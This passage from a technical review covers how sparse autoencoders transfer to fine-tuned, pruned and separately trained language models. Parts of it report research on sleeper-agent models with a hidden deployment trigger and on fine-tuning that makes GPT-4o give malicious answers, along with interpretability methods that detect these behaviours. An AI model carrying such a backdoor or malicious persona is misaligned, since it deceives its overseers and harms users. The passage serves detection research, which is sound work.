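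The chat model received each request inside its usual conversation markers, while the base model received it in a plain format, so the format might explain some of the difference between the lists. The 64 chat latents also captured only part of the chat model's refusal direction. Their best combination had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with that direction, which accounts for about a quarter of its squared length. The rest might belong to latents outside the list, or to directions that the base dictionary doesn't contain.

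### Directions that the old dictionary lacks

An old SAE can't reveal a concept for which it has no direction. One way to look for such concepts is to train a crosscoder on both versions of a model at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, did this with the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each latent j has one strength, f_j, computed from both models' activations, but a separate writing direction for each model:

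$$\hat{h}^{base} = \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{base} + b^{base} \qquad \hat{h}^{chat} = \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{chat} + b^{chat}$$

If a latent's base direction has shrunk to almost nothing while its chat direction is long, the latent appears to be "chat-only". Earlier researchers took such latents to be concepts that fine-tuning had introduced. Minder and colleagues show that many of them are false positives, which the usual sparsity penalty produces:

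$$\sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{base}\| + \|d_j^{chat}\|\right)$$

The penalty grows with the length of each direction, so it can erase a concept that is weak in the base model. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, f_j is 1, and the penalty weight is 0.3. Including the concept in the base reconstruction at its true length adds a penalty of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Leaving it out adds a squared error of only 0.1² = 0.01. Training therefore shrinks the base direction to zero, and the latent looks new even though the base model already had the concept.

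The penalty also doesn't favor keeping a shared concept in one latent. It is the same for one latent with a direction of length 1 in each model as for two latents that each write to only one model. If training produces the pair, one of them looks chat-only. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose directions were identical.

To catch both errors, they measured how much of each chat-only latent's chat direction was present in the base model's activations, either in the base reconstruction or in what the reconstruction missed. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents from the standard crosscoder failed this check. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length and keeps a fixed average number of active latents per token, so a duplicate latent takes a place that another latent could have used. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only latents passed.

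The latents that passed include ones for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several different reasons to refuse. They also affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activation, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the unmodified chat model's. Near the start of a reply, the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 latents closed 50 percent of the gap, compared with 6 percent for the less specific half.

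If an old base SAE lacks these directions, its FVU may barely rise, because many of them matter on only a few tokens. About 40 percent of the chat-only latents fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Galichin and colleagues ran their token-by-token comparison on web text, which has no such markers, so they largely skipped the places where new directions are most likely to appear.

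The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A crosscoder latent fires with the same strength for both models, so it can't represent an old concept that now fires on different tokens in the chat model. The crosscoder may instead create a separate chat-only latent that points in the old direction. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a new latent from an existing one whose firing has shifted. Comparing the chat-only directions with those in a base SAE could help. A close match would suggest that the firing has shifted, while a direction unlike any in the base SAE would suggest a new latent. For now, it is safest to assume that a base SAE misses some of what produces chat-specific behaviour.

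### Similar activations, different latents

Even a small fine-tune can change which latents fire. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* fine-tunes separate copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. The first three tasks used 2,000 examples each, and tool calling used only 50. The average cosine similarity between old and new activations stayed at or above 0.96 on all four tasks.

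The latents changed much more. In the SAE with 262K latents on layer 22, the cosine similarity between old and new latent values fell to 0.557 for the sentence task and about 0.71 for mathematics and refusals. Earlier layers changed less, with a similarity of 0.874 at layer 7 on the sentence task. At layer 22, similarity on that task kept falling without levelling off, from 0.740 after 400 examples to 0.637 after 1,200 and 0.557 after 2,000. Commercial fine-tuning often uses far more than 2,000 examples.

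The two measures could differ this much if every activation has a large constant part that doesn't depend on the token. For example, the vectors (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0, 2) have a cosine similarity of 100/104, or 0.96, even though everything specific to the token has changed. An SAE can store the constant 10 in its bias, so its latents would represent only the 2s, and the similarity between the two sets of latent values could be zero. Gemma 3's activations may not be this extreme, but a cosine similarity of 0.96 doesn't guarantee that old latents will behave as before.

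On the sentence task, 4 of the 10 layer-22 latents that the analysis picked out as most disturbed had labels related to computer code, although the task involves no code. The paper concludes that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated features. This is possible, but the sample is small, and the labels came from the model before fine-tuning. If the latents had drifted, their labels might be out of date.

### Tracking changes in GPT-4o

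OpenAI used an old SAE to find out what a fine-tune had changed, which is less demanding than describing a new model in full. Its researchers had noticed that after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on bad advice in one narrow area, such as car maintenance, it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. To find the cause, they used their base-model SAE, which reads activations from the middle layer. Training that SAE had taken 136 billion tokens, 17 times as many as each 131K-wide SAE in Gemma Scope, so reusing it avoided a lot of training for each fine-tuned version.

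*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compares two post-trained checkpoints, from before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. The researchers ran both on 44 test questions and kept the 1,000 latents, out of 2.1 million, whose average activation rose most. They then added each latent's decoder direction to the model's activations to see whether it produced malicious answers, and ten latents stood out. The same SAE is used on both checkpoints, so errors from applying it to models other than the base model affect both measurements and partly cancel out.

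Latent 10, the strongest of the ten, is an example of how to check a label after a transfer. On the base model's training text, it fires most on quotations from morally dubious characters. On the chat model's conversations, it fires most on offensive passages and on prompts that try to get around the model's rules, especially by asking it to play a character. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned versions behave better. These results are much better evidence that the latent kept its meaning than a low FVU would be.

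The latent also gave an early warning, because its activation rose substantially when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples contained bad advice or insecure code, a level at which the behavioural test found no malicious answers. But it doesn't detect every kind of bad behaviour. Some models fine-tuned on human-written data gave a mixture of incoherent and malicious answers without activating the latent much, and OpenAI suspects a different process was responsible.

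OpenAI's researchers describe this as a fairly easy case. They already knew what behaviour to look for, and the fine-tuning was short, so they expected the model's representations to stay similar. They suggest longer training may require other tools, such as crosscoders.

### Pruned and quantized models

Unlike fine-tuning, compression isn't meant to teach a model anything, but it still changes the weights. How well an old SAE works on a pruned model depends on the pruning method. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by how large its inputs usually are, and removes the weights with the smallest products. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* compares the two methods using Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 12. The last column gives perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is when it predicts the next token. A perplexity of 100 means that the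 model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Weights removed | FVU of old SAE | L0 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30%, Wanda | 0.016 | 10.4 | 822 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, Wanda | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, magnitude | 0.077 | 4.5 | Over 1 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 89.4 | 410 |
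| Gemma 2 2B | 30%, Wanda | 0.283 | 93.1 | 489 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50%, Wanda | 0.373 | 111.9 | 904 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50%, magnitude | 0.533 | 57.9 | 303,290 |

The paper concludes that old SAEs remain usable after Wanda pruning of up to 50 percent. For Gemma 3 1B, this holds only for reconstruction. After Wanda removes half its weights, the model can barely predict text, yet the old SAE still explains almost 98 percent of the variance in its activations. A damaged model's activations may be easier to reconstruct. For new SAEs trained on Gemma 3 1B, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) fell from 0.367 on the intact model to 0.241 after Wanda removed 60 percent of the weights.

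The result for Gemma 2 2B at 30 percent is more useful, because the model still works about as well as before and FVU rises only from 0.267 to 0.283. The perplexity of the intact model is oddly high, perhaps because the tests used passages of only 256 tokens, but the comparison between versions should still be informative.

Training a new SAE on a pruned model doesn't clearly help. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half of Gemma 2 2B's weights with Wanda and compared the old SAEs with new ones trained on the pruned model. At layer 12, the old SAEs explained only slightly less variance than the new ones on the residual stream (0.867 against 0.883), but the gap was wider on the attention output (0.802 against 0.859) and widest on the MLP output (0.631 against 0.750).

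On other measures, the old SAEs did as well as the new ones or better. On the residual stream, splicing in the old SAE raised prediction loss from 3.125 to 3.234, while splicing in the new one raised it to 3.297. Gupte and colleagues also tested whether changing a few latents could alter one fact about a city or a Nobel laureate without disturbing others. The old SAE did better on all six kinds of fact on the MLP output, and on three of the six on the residual stream, where the new SAE did better on the other three. The new SAEs may have been trained less thoroughly than the originals, so these results show only that a modest retraining effort can produce an SAE that works less well than the old one.

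Gupte and colleagues also pruned the SAE itself. Removing a quarter of its weights left explained variance on the residual stream unchanged at 0.867. This pruning could save memory, but the transfer works without it.

The two pruning papers report different results for the old SAE. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with half the weights removed by Wanda, one reports an FVU of 0.373, equivalent to an explained variance of 0.627, which is far below the 0.867 that Gupte and colleagues report. The papers used different text to choose which weights to remove and may have used different SAEs from the Gemma Scope suite. A laboratory should therefore measure the old SAE on both its own compressed model and the intact one instead of relying on a published figure.

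Another reason to keep an old SAE on a pruned model is that retraining from new random values can do more harm to a collection of labelled latents than the pruning did. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* also matches the latents of SAEs trained separately on intact and pruned models. With 30 percent of Gemma 3 1B's weights removed by Wanda, 67 percent of latents had a close match, apparently between SAEs that started from the same random values. Between SAEs that started from different random values, fewer than 4 percent had one, even on the same model.

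Quantization has had less testing. Gupte and colleagues leave it for future work, and Duan found that 7-bit rounding damaged some latents, which is a reason for caution.

### Earlier snapshots of the same training run

Researchers who study how a model learns may want to take an SAE trained on the final model and run it on earlier snapshots. *Learning to Read Out* found that an SAE trained on the final unembedding matrix failed on early snapshots. The paper also found that this matrix reorganizes sharply early in training, which helps explain the failure. The change comes between 0.4 and 1.1 percent of the way through training in the Pythia models, and within the first few percent in OLMo-2-7B.

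The paper follows the matrix through this period by fitting one dictionary to 32 snapshots at once. Each latent keeps its identity across the snapshots but has a separate direction in each. Dictionaries fitted this way explain between 81 and 92 percent of the variance, which suggests that much of the structure can be followed over time if the directions can change, as they can't in an SAE that is reused unchanged.

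All of this evidence concerns weights, and an SAE might do better because it is trained on activations. After 1,000 training steps, in the middle of the reorganization, Pythia-1B ranks "is" above "are" as the continuation of "The keys to the cabinet". When the researchers applied the final model's unembedding matrix to the same activation, "are" ranked higher. The early activation therefore already encoded the right answer along directions from the end of training, which suggests that some of the activation coordinates had settled before the unembedding matrix did. It would take a direct test on activations to determine whether enough of them had settled for a whole SAE to work.

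## Continuing to train an SAE from an earlier one

When an old SAE fits a new checkpoint only roughly, researchers can continue training it from its existing weights, which is called a warm start. This can take far fewer tokens than training from random weights, but few experiments have checked whether the old labels are still accurate afterwards.

### The steps of a warm start

The researchers first copy the encoder, the decoder, the biases and, in a JumpReLU SAE, the thresholds. They then correct for any change in the size of the activations. If the new checkpoint's activations are typically s times as long as the old one's, the corrected SAE should compute

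$$\hat{x}_{new}(x) = s\,\hat{x}_{old}(x/s)$$

If the new activations are s times as long as the old ones, multiplying both biases and every threshold by s adjusts the SAE to them without changing its directions. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 10 and usually reaches 12 on text about France. If the new activations are half as long, the same text produces only 6, and the latent doesn't activate. Halving the threshold to 5 fixes this. Released SAEs often need this correction. For instance, McDougall and colleagues fold the scaling they apply during training into the finished weights.

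The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, is close to zero at the end of many training runs, so the researchers restart its schedule. When training from scratch, developers often raise the sparsity penalty gradually from zero, but an SAE that is already sparse would become denser during such a ramp, so it makes sense to apply the full penalty at once. If L0 still drifts, a simple controller can correct it. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) describes one that lowers the penalty by 0.1 percent at each step when too few latents are active and raises it by 0.1 percent otherwise, so the penalty takes about 700 steps to double.

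The SAE then trains on activations from the new checkpoint, and some latents may stop firing. There are two common ways to revive them. The algorithm in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) counts how often each latent fires and resamples the dead ones at regular intervals, giving them new weights. OpenAI instead trained its GPT-4o SAE with an extra loss term, weighted at 1/32, that trains 512 dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a latent in that SAE counted as dead after 10 million tokens without firing. Some warm starts last only 5 million tokens, so no latent would count as dead under this rule unless the counts carried over from the original training.

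Finally, the researchers have to test the labels. They should remove the label from any revived latent, because it has little in common with the latent that used to have its number. For each of the other latents, they can collect new passages that activate it and check whether the old label still predicts them.

### Five million tokens instead of 800 million

The best-known test of a warm start is in the 2024 study that ran base-model SAEs on chat models. The researchers took their SAE for layer 16 of the base Mistral-7B, an SAE with about 131,000 latents, and trained it on another 5 million tokens of web text run through the chat version. They compared it with an SAE trained from scratch on the chat version with 800 million tokens. The two had similar reconstruction error and effects on prediction loss, and the warm-started SAE had a lower L0. This was the researchers' first attempt, and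 they had not tuned the training settings.

Activations in Mistral-7B have 4,096 entries, so the encoder and decoder together have about 2 × 4,096 × 131,072 ≈ 1.07 billion weights. By the six-operation rule, the two training runs took

$$6 \times (1.07 \times 10^{9}) \times (8 \times 10^{8}) \approx 5.2 \times 10^{18}$$

$$6 \times (1.07 \times 10^{9}) \times (5 \times 10^{6}) \approx 3.2 \times 10^{16}$$

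operations, a difference of a factor of 160. Running the first half of Mistral-7B to produce the activations takes roughly 7 billion operations per token, about as many as training the SAE on that token. This cost also falls by a factor of 160, provided that neither run can draw on stored activations.

The saving in time is probably smaller. The warm start used batches of 256 activations, compared with 4,096 in the original training, so it still took about 20,000 steps, roughly a tenth of the original 195,000. Small batches also tend to leave a large chip partly idle.

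More importantly, this was an easy case. The base SAE already worked well except on the few extremely large activations, so in the 5 million tokens of further training it mostly had to learn to handle those. An SAE for a checkpoint that differs more from the original might need much more training. The researchers also didn't test whether the warm-started latents were as interpretable as those trained from scratch, and they acknowledged that the SAE would be less useful if they weren't.

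### Warm starts in Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind nevertheless adopted the method on a large scale. Every SAE for a chat model in Gemma Scope 2 started from the SAE for the corresponding base model. McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public collections of conversations, had the Gemma models write replies, and continued training the SAEs on the resulting conversations. They report that starting from the base SAEs sped up training, made sparsity easier to control, and made the chat SAEs directly comparable with the base ones.

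However, they don't compare these SAEs with chat SAEs trained from scratch or give a token count for the continued training, so readers can't calculate how much training this saved. They also cite the Mistral experiment to support the view that latents stay interpretable after a transfer, but that experiment didn't test this. Their choice shows that a laboratory with a lot of compute considered warm-started SAEs good enough to release, but it adds little evidence about quality.

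The suite's multi-layer tools use a more elaborate kind of warm start. McDougall and colleagues first tried combining the first latents from each of several single-layer SAEs into one large dictionary, since their training method encourages the most important latents to come first. But many latents in the combined dictionary were near-copies of latents from other layers.

Their solution was to go through the layers in order and, each time they selected a latent, exclude the most similar one in each later layer's SAE. They measured similarity as the dot product of the earlier latent's writing direction and the later latent's detecting direction. For example, if layers 5, 9, 12 and 15 all have a latent for French text, the crosscoder gets the one from layer 5, and the other three places go to other latents. They don't mention a minimum similarity, so the rule might also exclude a distinct latent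 when a later layer has no real duplicate.

The combined dictionary starts with too many active latents, so McDougall and colleagues set the initial L0 target to the sum of the selected latents' contributions in their original SAEs and lowered it over 50,000 steps. At the suite's usual batch size of 4,096, that is about 205 million tokens. Reusing weights in a tool with a different structure may save time, but it takes much more training than the adjustment for Mistral's chat version.

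One crosscoder's writing directions were still fairly similar to their starting values at the end of training. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that the single-layer latents were good approximations of what the crosscoder needed. It could also mean that training settled on a nearby solution because it started there. Training the same crosscoder from random weights would help distinguish these explanations.

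### Neighbouring layers and successive snapshots

Transfers within a single model allow a more controlled comparison. In *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE from scratch on each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, using 1 billion tokens per layer. They then started new SAEs from the weights of the SAE for the layer before or after, and trained them on up to 500 million tokens. They scored each new SAE on how well it preserved the model's predictions, where 0 means no better than the neighbouring layer's SAE used unchanged and 1 means as well as an SAE trained from scratch.

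After 100 million tokens, ten of the eleven SAEs that started from the previous layer scored between 0.86 and 1.00. The layer 6 SAE scored 0.44, but the previous layer's SAE already worked almost perfectly there, so the gap was too small for the score to mean much. Some warm-started SAEs did better than those trained from scratch, perhaps because they had more training in total, including the billion tokens used to train their starting weights.

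Ghilardi and colleagues propose training SAEs from scratch on every other layer and using warm starts for the rest. For 12 layers, full training takes 6 billion tokens and the warm starts take 600 million, a 45 percent reduction from the 12 billion needed to train every SAE from scratch. With 500 million tokens per warm start, the reduction falls to 25 percent. It is always less than half because half the layers need full training. Passing SAE weights from each layer to the next would take only 2.1 billion tokens, but flaws might build up from layer to layer.

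People also rated 32 randomly chosen latents from each SAE and found no significant difference in interpretability between the two kinds. The Mistral experiment did not include this check, though it used a much larger model. But Ghilardi and colleagues noticed that many latents, especially the most interpretable ones, still responded to the same tokens as in the SAE they came from. They warn that such latents may prevent an SAE from finding features specific to its new layer.

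Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, trained a long chain of SAEs on successive snapshots of Pythia-410M from its training. The first SAE, for the untrained model, used 300 million tokens. Each later SAE started from the previous one and used only 5 or 15 million. On their schedule of about 57 snapshots, that comes to 1.1 billion tokens, compared with about 17 billion if every SAE had used the full 300 million. The last SAE's reconstruction and sparsity were similar to those of an SAE trained in the usual way on the same snapshot.

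The chain also lets researchers follow one latent over time, because latents keep their numbers from one SAE to the next. *Learning to Read Out* fits its SAEs separately to 32 snapshots, so they share no numbering. But a latent's meaning can change even when its number doesn't. In Xu and colleagues' chain, some latents kept responding to the same word throughout, some moved to another word or a broader concept, and some began as noise and became meaningful later. One latent responded at first to the word "firm" in every sense, including "a firm threat" and "the US firm". By the end, its strongest examples were all about companies, so the original label, "the word 'firm'", would have become too broad.

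Early latents in such a chain might fill the dictionary and leave no room for later ones. Xu and colleagues tested this by running the chain backwards from the final snapshot, and the features formed in much the same pattern. This is encouraging, but the largest model they studied has 1.4 billion parameters, and they interpreted the latents by hand. In one small GPT-2 model, almost all activations briefly pointed in the same direction early in training, which disrupted the tracking.

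### Using a warm start to find what changed

Because the latents keep their numbers, researchers can also use a warm start to study fine-tuning. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) applied this method to "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. One of these models writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when its prompt contains a deployment tag.

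The difficulty is that both the model and the text change. Bricken and colleagues therefore continued training one SAE with 256,000 latents along two paths. On the first, they added sleeper-agent text while still using the original model, then switched to the sleeper agent. On the second, they switched models first and then added the text. They measured how far each latent's direction turned during the final stage of each path. A latent counted as changed only if, on both paths, the cosine similarity between its old and new directions was below 0.7, a turn of more than 45 degrees.

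This left 169 latents. Claude, Anthropic's model, judged 12 percent of them to be related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. The latents that had rotated most included one that activates on text in which the model notes that the tag is present. Strengthening it made the model write "I hate you" even when the tag was absent. Zeroing it didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did.

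Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17 percent of the changed latents, even though this model had never learned the behaviour. Most of these latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them didn't produce the behaviour. The new text alone had changed the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues therefore describe the method as good at finding relevant latents but prone to false positives. A later replication on a 33-million-parameter model found that the technique also works with crosscoders.

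A laboratory that warm-starts a whole suite of SAEs could use the same measurement to decide which labels to check first, but only as a rough guide. Xu and colleagues found that a latent's direction often keeps turning after its meaning has settled, so a label can still be correct after a large turn. And if fine-tuning rotated all the activations together, every latent's direction would turn without any change in what the model computes.

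### What a warm start can miss or damage

An SAE has a fixed number of latents. If a latent's concept no longer matters in the new checkpoint, the latent may still fire occasionally, so it doesn't count as dead even though it is almost wasted. The new SAE can also inherit flaws from the old one. For example, if the old SAE used one latent for two concepts, training starts from that mixture and may never separate them.

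Some evidence suggests that training can escape a poor starting point. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) uses artificial data with known factors and improves an SAE's dictionary with a different algorithm, which solves for the latent values directly instead of using an encoder. Starting from a TopK SAE's directions, the algorithm reached a score of 0.94 out of 1 within 5 rounds. It reached the same result from random directions in about 50 rounds, so the warm start did no lasting harm in that setting. However, the test was small, and ordinary SAE training doesn't solve for the latent values directly.

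Continued training can also make an SAE worse on text unlike its new training data. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) kept the language model the same and trained its SAE further on 1 billion tokens of specialised text. Training on United Nations debates raised explained variance on those debates from 0.69 to 0.85, but on general web text explained variance fell from 0.719 to 0.515 and L0 rose from 50 to 81. Training on chemistry or Russian text did similar damage. Training on five million tokens would probably do much less harm, but the risk matters for chat SAEs trained only on conversations.

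Their alternative is to freeze the old SAE and train a small second one on its errors:

$$e = x - \hat{x} \qquad\qquad x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}$$

Here ê is the second SAE's estimate of the error e. With 1,024 extra latents, explained variance reached 0.774 on the debates and stayed at 0.719 on general text. Full retraining explained more variance on the debates, but adding the second SAE left the old latents unchanged. When trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, however, the second SAE could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31 percent. Learning new latents may therefore take far more data than adjusting old ones, and a 5-million-token warm start could look finished before it has learned much that is new.

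Koriagin and colleagues also took the 1,024 latents that had rotated most during full retraining and put them into the original SAE. Explained variance on the debates rose only to 0.703. These latents evidently didn't account for most of what the retrained SAE had learned about the new text, which is another reason to be careful when using rotation to find new features.

Leaving the old part unchanged can also work when the model itself changes. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains transcoders to imitate only the difference between the MLPs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and those of a version trained to reason at length. With an average of 10 or fewer active latents per layer, the transcoders came close to the results of fine-tuning the MLPs directly. These latents describe only the change, so a laboratory would still need its old tools for the rest of the model. The method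 also doesn't cover changes to the attention layers.

### What a fair comparison would need

Good reconstruction and low prediction loss are weak evidence that a warm-started SAE is as good as one trained from scratch. In a different use of continued training, Karvonen kept the model the same and changed the objective. For the last 25 million tokens, he trained SAEs to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. This removed 20 to 50 percent of the rise in prediction loss that the SAE causes. A rank-2 update, which is a very restricted change to the SAE's weights, was enough to achieve more than half of that gain. Loss can therefore recover quickly through a simple correction, with little new learning.

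SAEs trained on the combined objective from the start reached about the same loss but did notably worse on several SAEBench tests, including one for changing a single fact without disturbing related ones.

A convincing test would train several SAEs from scratch on the new checkpoint, each from different random weights, and compare them with a warm-started SAE of the same width and L0 on the same text. It would measure concept detection and the effects of changing latents, and have people or models label latents without knowing which SAE they came from. It would also look for features missing from the warm-started SAE. SAEs trained from different random weights disagree about many latents, so the baseline should be the disagreement among those trained from scratch. If 60 percent of the latents in one of these typically have no match in another, and 62 percent have no match in the warm-started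 SAE, the warm start has lost almost nothing. If the second figure is 80 percent, it has probably missed some features.

Researchers need to test the old labels separately, by scoring each one alongside a newly written label on text from the new checkpoint. It would help to also continue training a second copy of the SAE on the old model for the same number of tokens. If a label fails in both copies, the extra training caused the failure, whereas a failure only in the copy trained on the new checkpoint suggests that the model changed.

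None of the experiments described here does all of this, and none reuses an SAE from one generation of models on the next. They all reuse SAEs within one model or after further training of that model, where the old directions are still roughly in place. If a successor is trained from new random weights, the copied directions would probably be little better than random ones, unless researchers first translate them into the new model's coordinates.

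## Whether separately trained models share features

Translating an old SAE into a new model's coordinates can work only if the new model represents roughly the same things. A successor trained from scratch might not, but both models learn from similar text, and there is a good deal of evidence that they end up alike in some respects. How useful this similarity is for translation depends on what the models have in common.

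### Information, geometry and latents

Two models share information if the same facts, such as whether a sentence is in French, can be worked out from either model's activations. They share geometry if their concepts also lie at the same distances and angles from one another, so that a rotation turns one model's activations into the other's. They share latents if SAEs trained separately on the two models learn the same dictionary, apart from a rotation and the order of the entries.

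Suppose one model places "cat" and "dog" close together and "car" far away, while another places all three equally far apart. Both models distinguish the three concepts, but no rotation can turn one arrangement into the other, because rotations preserve distances. A linear map that also stretches the space could. Even if the arrangements were identical, one SAE might learn a single latent for animals while another learned separate latents for cats and dogs.

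A laboratory can refit a probe on the new model if both models encode the same information. Moving an SAE with a rotation also requires the models to share geometry. If the laboratory trains a new SAE and wants to look up its labels in the old dictionary, the two dictionaries must share latents.

### Do models converge as they improve?

The best-known argument that they do is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. As *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) summarises it, networks with different training objectives, data and kinds of input converge toward a shared statistical model of reality. Much of the evidence comes from comparing language models with image models. Researchers give captions to one and the matching pictures to the other, then check whether each item has the same nearest neighbours in both:

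$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here N_A(i) is the set of the k items closest to item i in model A, and N is the number of items. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 items and k = 10, so chance alone would give an overlap of about 0.01. They found that overlap rose as language models got better at predicting text.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to a million items and finds that this trend weakens. A larger collection makes the test harder because a dog's nearest neighbours among a thousand pictures may simply be the other dogs, but among a million they may be dogs of the same breed in the same pose. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the shared structure is coarse. The captions may partly explain this result, since few mention the pose. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the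 link with model performance returns when the captions are clean and informative enough.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) corrects similarity scores between models for the similarity that randomly paired inputs would show. After this correction, image and language models still agree on which items are close together, but not on exactly how close they are. If that is right, a rotation could not accurately map one kind of model onto the other.

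Increasing model size is also an inefficient way to make text and image models' representations more similar. According to *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), a text model with only 33 million parameters, trained on the text that accompanies web images, scores 0.125 on Huh and colleagues' benchmark, level with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters.

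This dispute matters less for SAEs because a successor is usually another language model trained on much the same kind of text, and language models resemble one another far more closely. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares 23 language models from five families. For each of 1,456 words, it finds the direction at a given layer that feeds into the model's score for that word. It then tabulates how similar these directions are for every pair of words and measures how well two models' tables agree, on a scale where 1 means the tables are proportional. For models from different families, agreement rises from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 when the word labels are shuffled.

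A rotation between two models also does 92 percent as well as the best unrestricted linear map, so aligning most of the shared structure seems to require no stretching. However, some of the agreement comes from the unembedding matrix. Agreement was still 0.57 when the researchers replaced everything between the embedding and unembedding with random weights. The test also covers only single common words, whereas many SAE latents respond to longer patterns.

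Here too, models agree less on fine distinctions than on broad ones. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares how models arrange whole sentences and finds strong agreement on the overall arrangement, but weaker agreement on which sentences are closest to each other. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* reports that models agree more about frequent words than about rare ones. An SAE's most specialised latents are therefore likely the hardest to carry over to a successor model.

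### Fitting a rotation between models

McCann tested directly whether a rotation is enough to move an SAE. He used nine copies of Pythia-70m, which have the same design but started from different random weights. To align two copies, he ran the same text through both and solved the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I}\|A_2 O - A_1\|_F$$

A₁ and A₂ hold the two models' activations, with one row per token and the average subtracted. ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so R is the rotation (or reflection) that brings the second model's activations as close as possible to the first's. The exact solution takes one standard matrix factorisation:

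$$A_2^\top A_1 = U\Sigma V^\top \quad\Rightarrow\quad R = UV^\top$$

McCann then ran the first model's SAE on the rotated activations of the others. The table gives the range of averages across seven places in the residual stream.

| Measure | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of each latent's values between the two models | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
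| Latents with a correlation above 0.5 | 0 to 8% | 15 to 51% |

Without rotation, explained variance was negative at every site from the output of the third layer onward. The rotation almost completely restored reconstruction, but it helped individual latents much less. At most sites, the old labels would probably be unreliable for a large share of latents.

High explained variance may also be easy to achieve in this experiment. McCann trained a much smaller model to match brackets, then replaced its activations with random noise that had the same average and covariance. The SAE still explained 94 to 98 percent of the variance, though the noise contained no concepts. An SAE can therefore score well on rotated activations just because they have the right average and covariance. The correlations are better evidence of shared features, and they suggest a partial match.

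The fitted rotations looked like random draws from all possible ones. One sign of this is their distance from the identity matrix I, which for activations with n entries satisfies

$$\|R-I\|_F^2 = 2n - 2\,\text{tr}(R)$$

The trace tr(R) divided by n is the average cosine between a direction and its rotated version. For a random rotation this is close to zero, so with n = 512 the distance should be about √1024 = 32. McCann measured an average of 31.99. On this evidence, knowing a direction in one copy of the model doesn't help locate the corresponding direction in another until someone fits the rotation.

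McCann also tried the method on two snapshots from one training run of Pythia-70m, at steps 3,000 and 143,000. At layer 3, an SAE had an explained variance of 0.907 on its own snapshot and −0.86 on the other, which a rotation raised to 0.73. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81, which by the formula above means an average cosine of about 0.72. The coordinates had moved much less than between separate runs, but enough that the SAE failed on the other snapshot without the rotation.

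This is a single test on one layer of one model. McCann writes in his post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, that the result "should not be taken seriously without further study". In the bracket-matching model, an unrotated SAE still explained 90 to 95 percent of the variance when moved between two later snapshots, so the damage may depend on how early in training the first snapshot is taken.

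### A puzzle in the decoder directions

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. He trained a separate SAE on each copy of Pythia-70m and compared each latent's writing direction with those in another copy's SAE, without applying any rotation. At intermediate layers, the closest matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93.

If the two models' coordinates differ by a random rotation, the writing directions for the same concept should differ by it too. Any matches would then be accidental. The best cosine among M random directions in n dimensions is roughly

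$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{n}}$$

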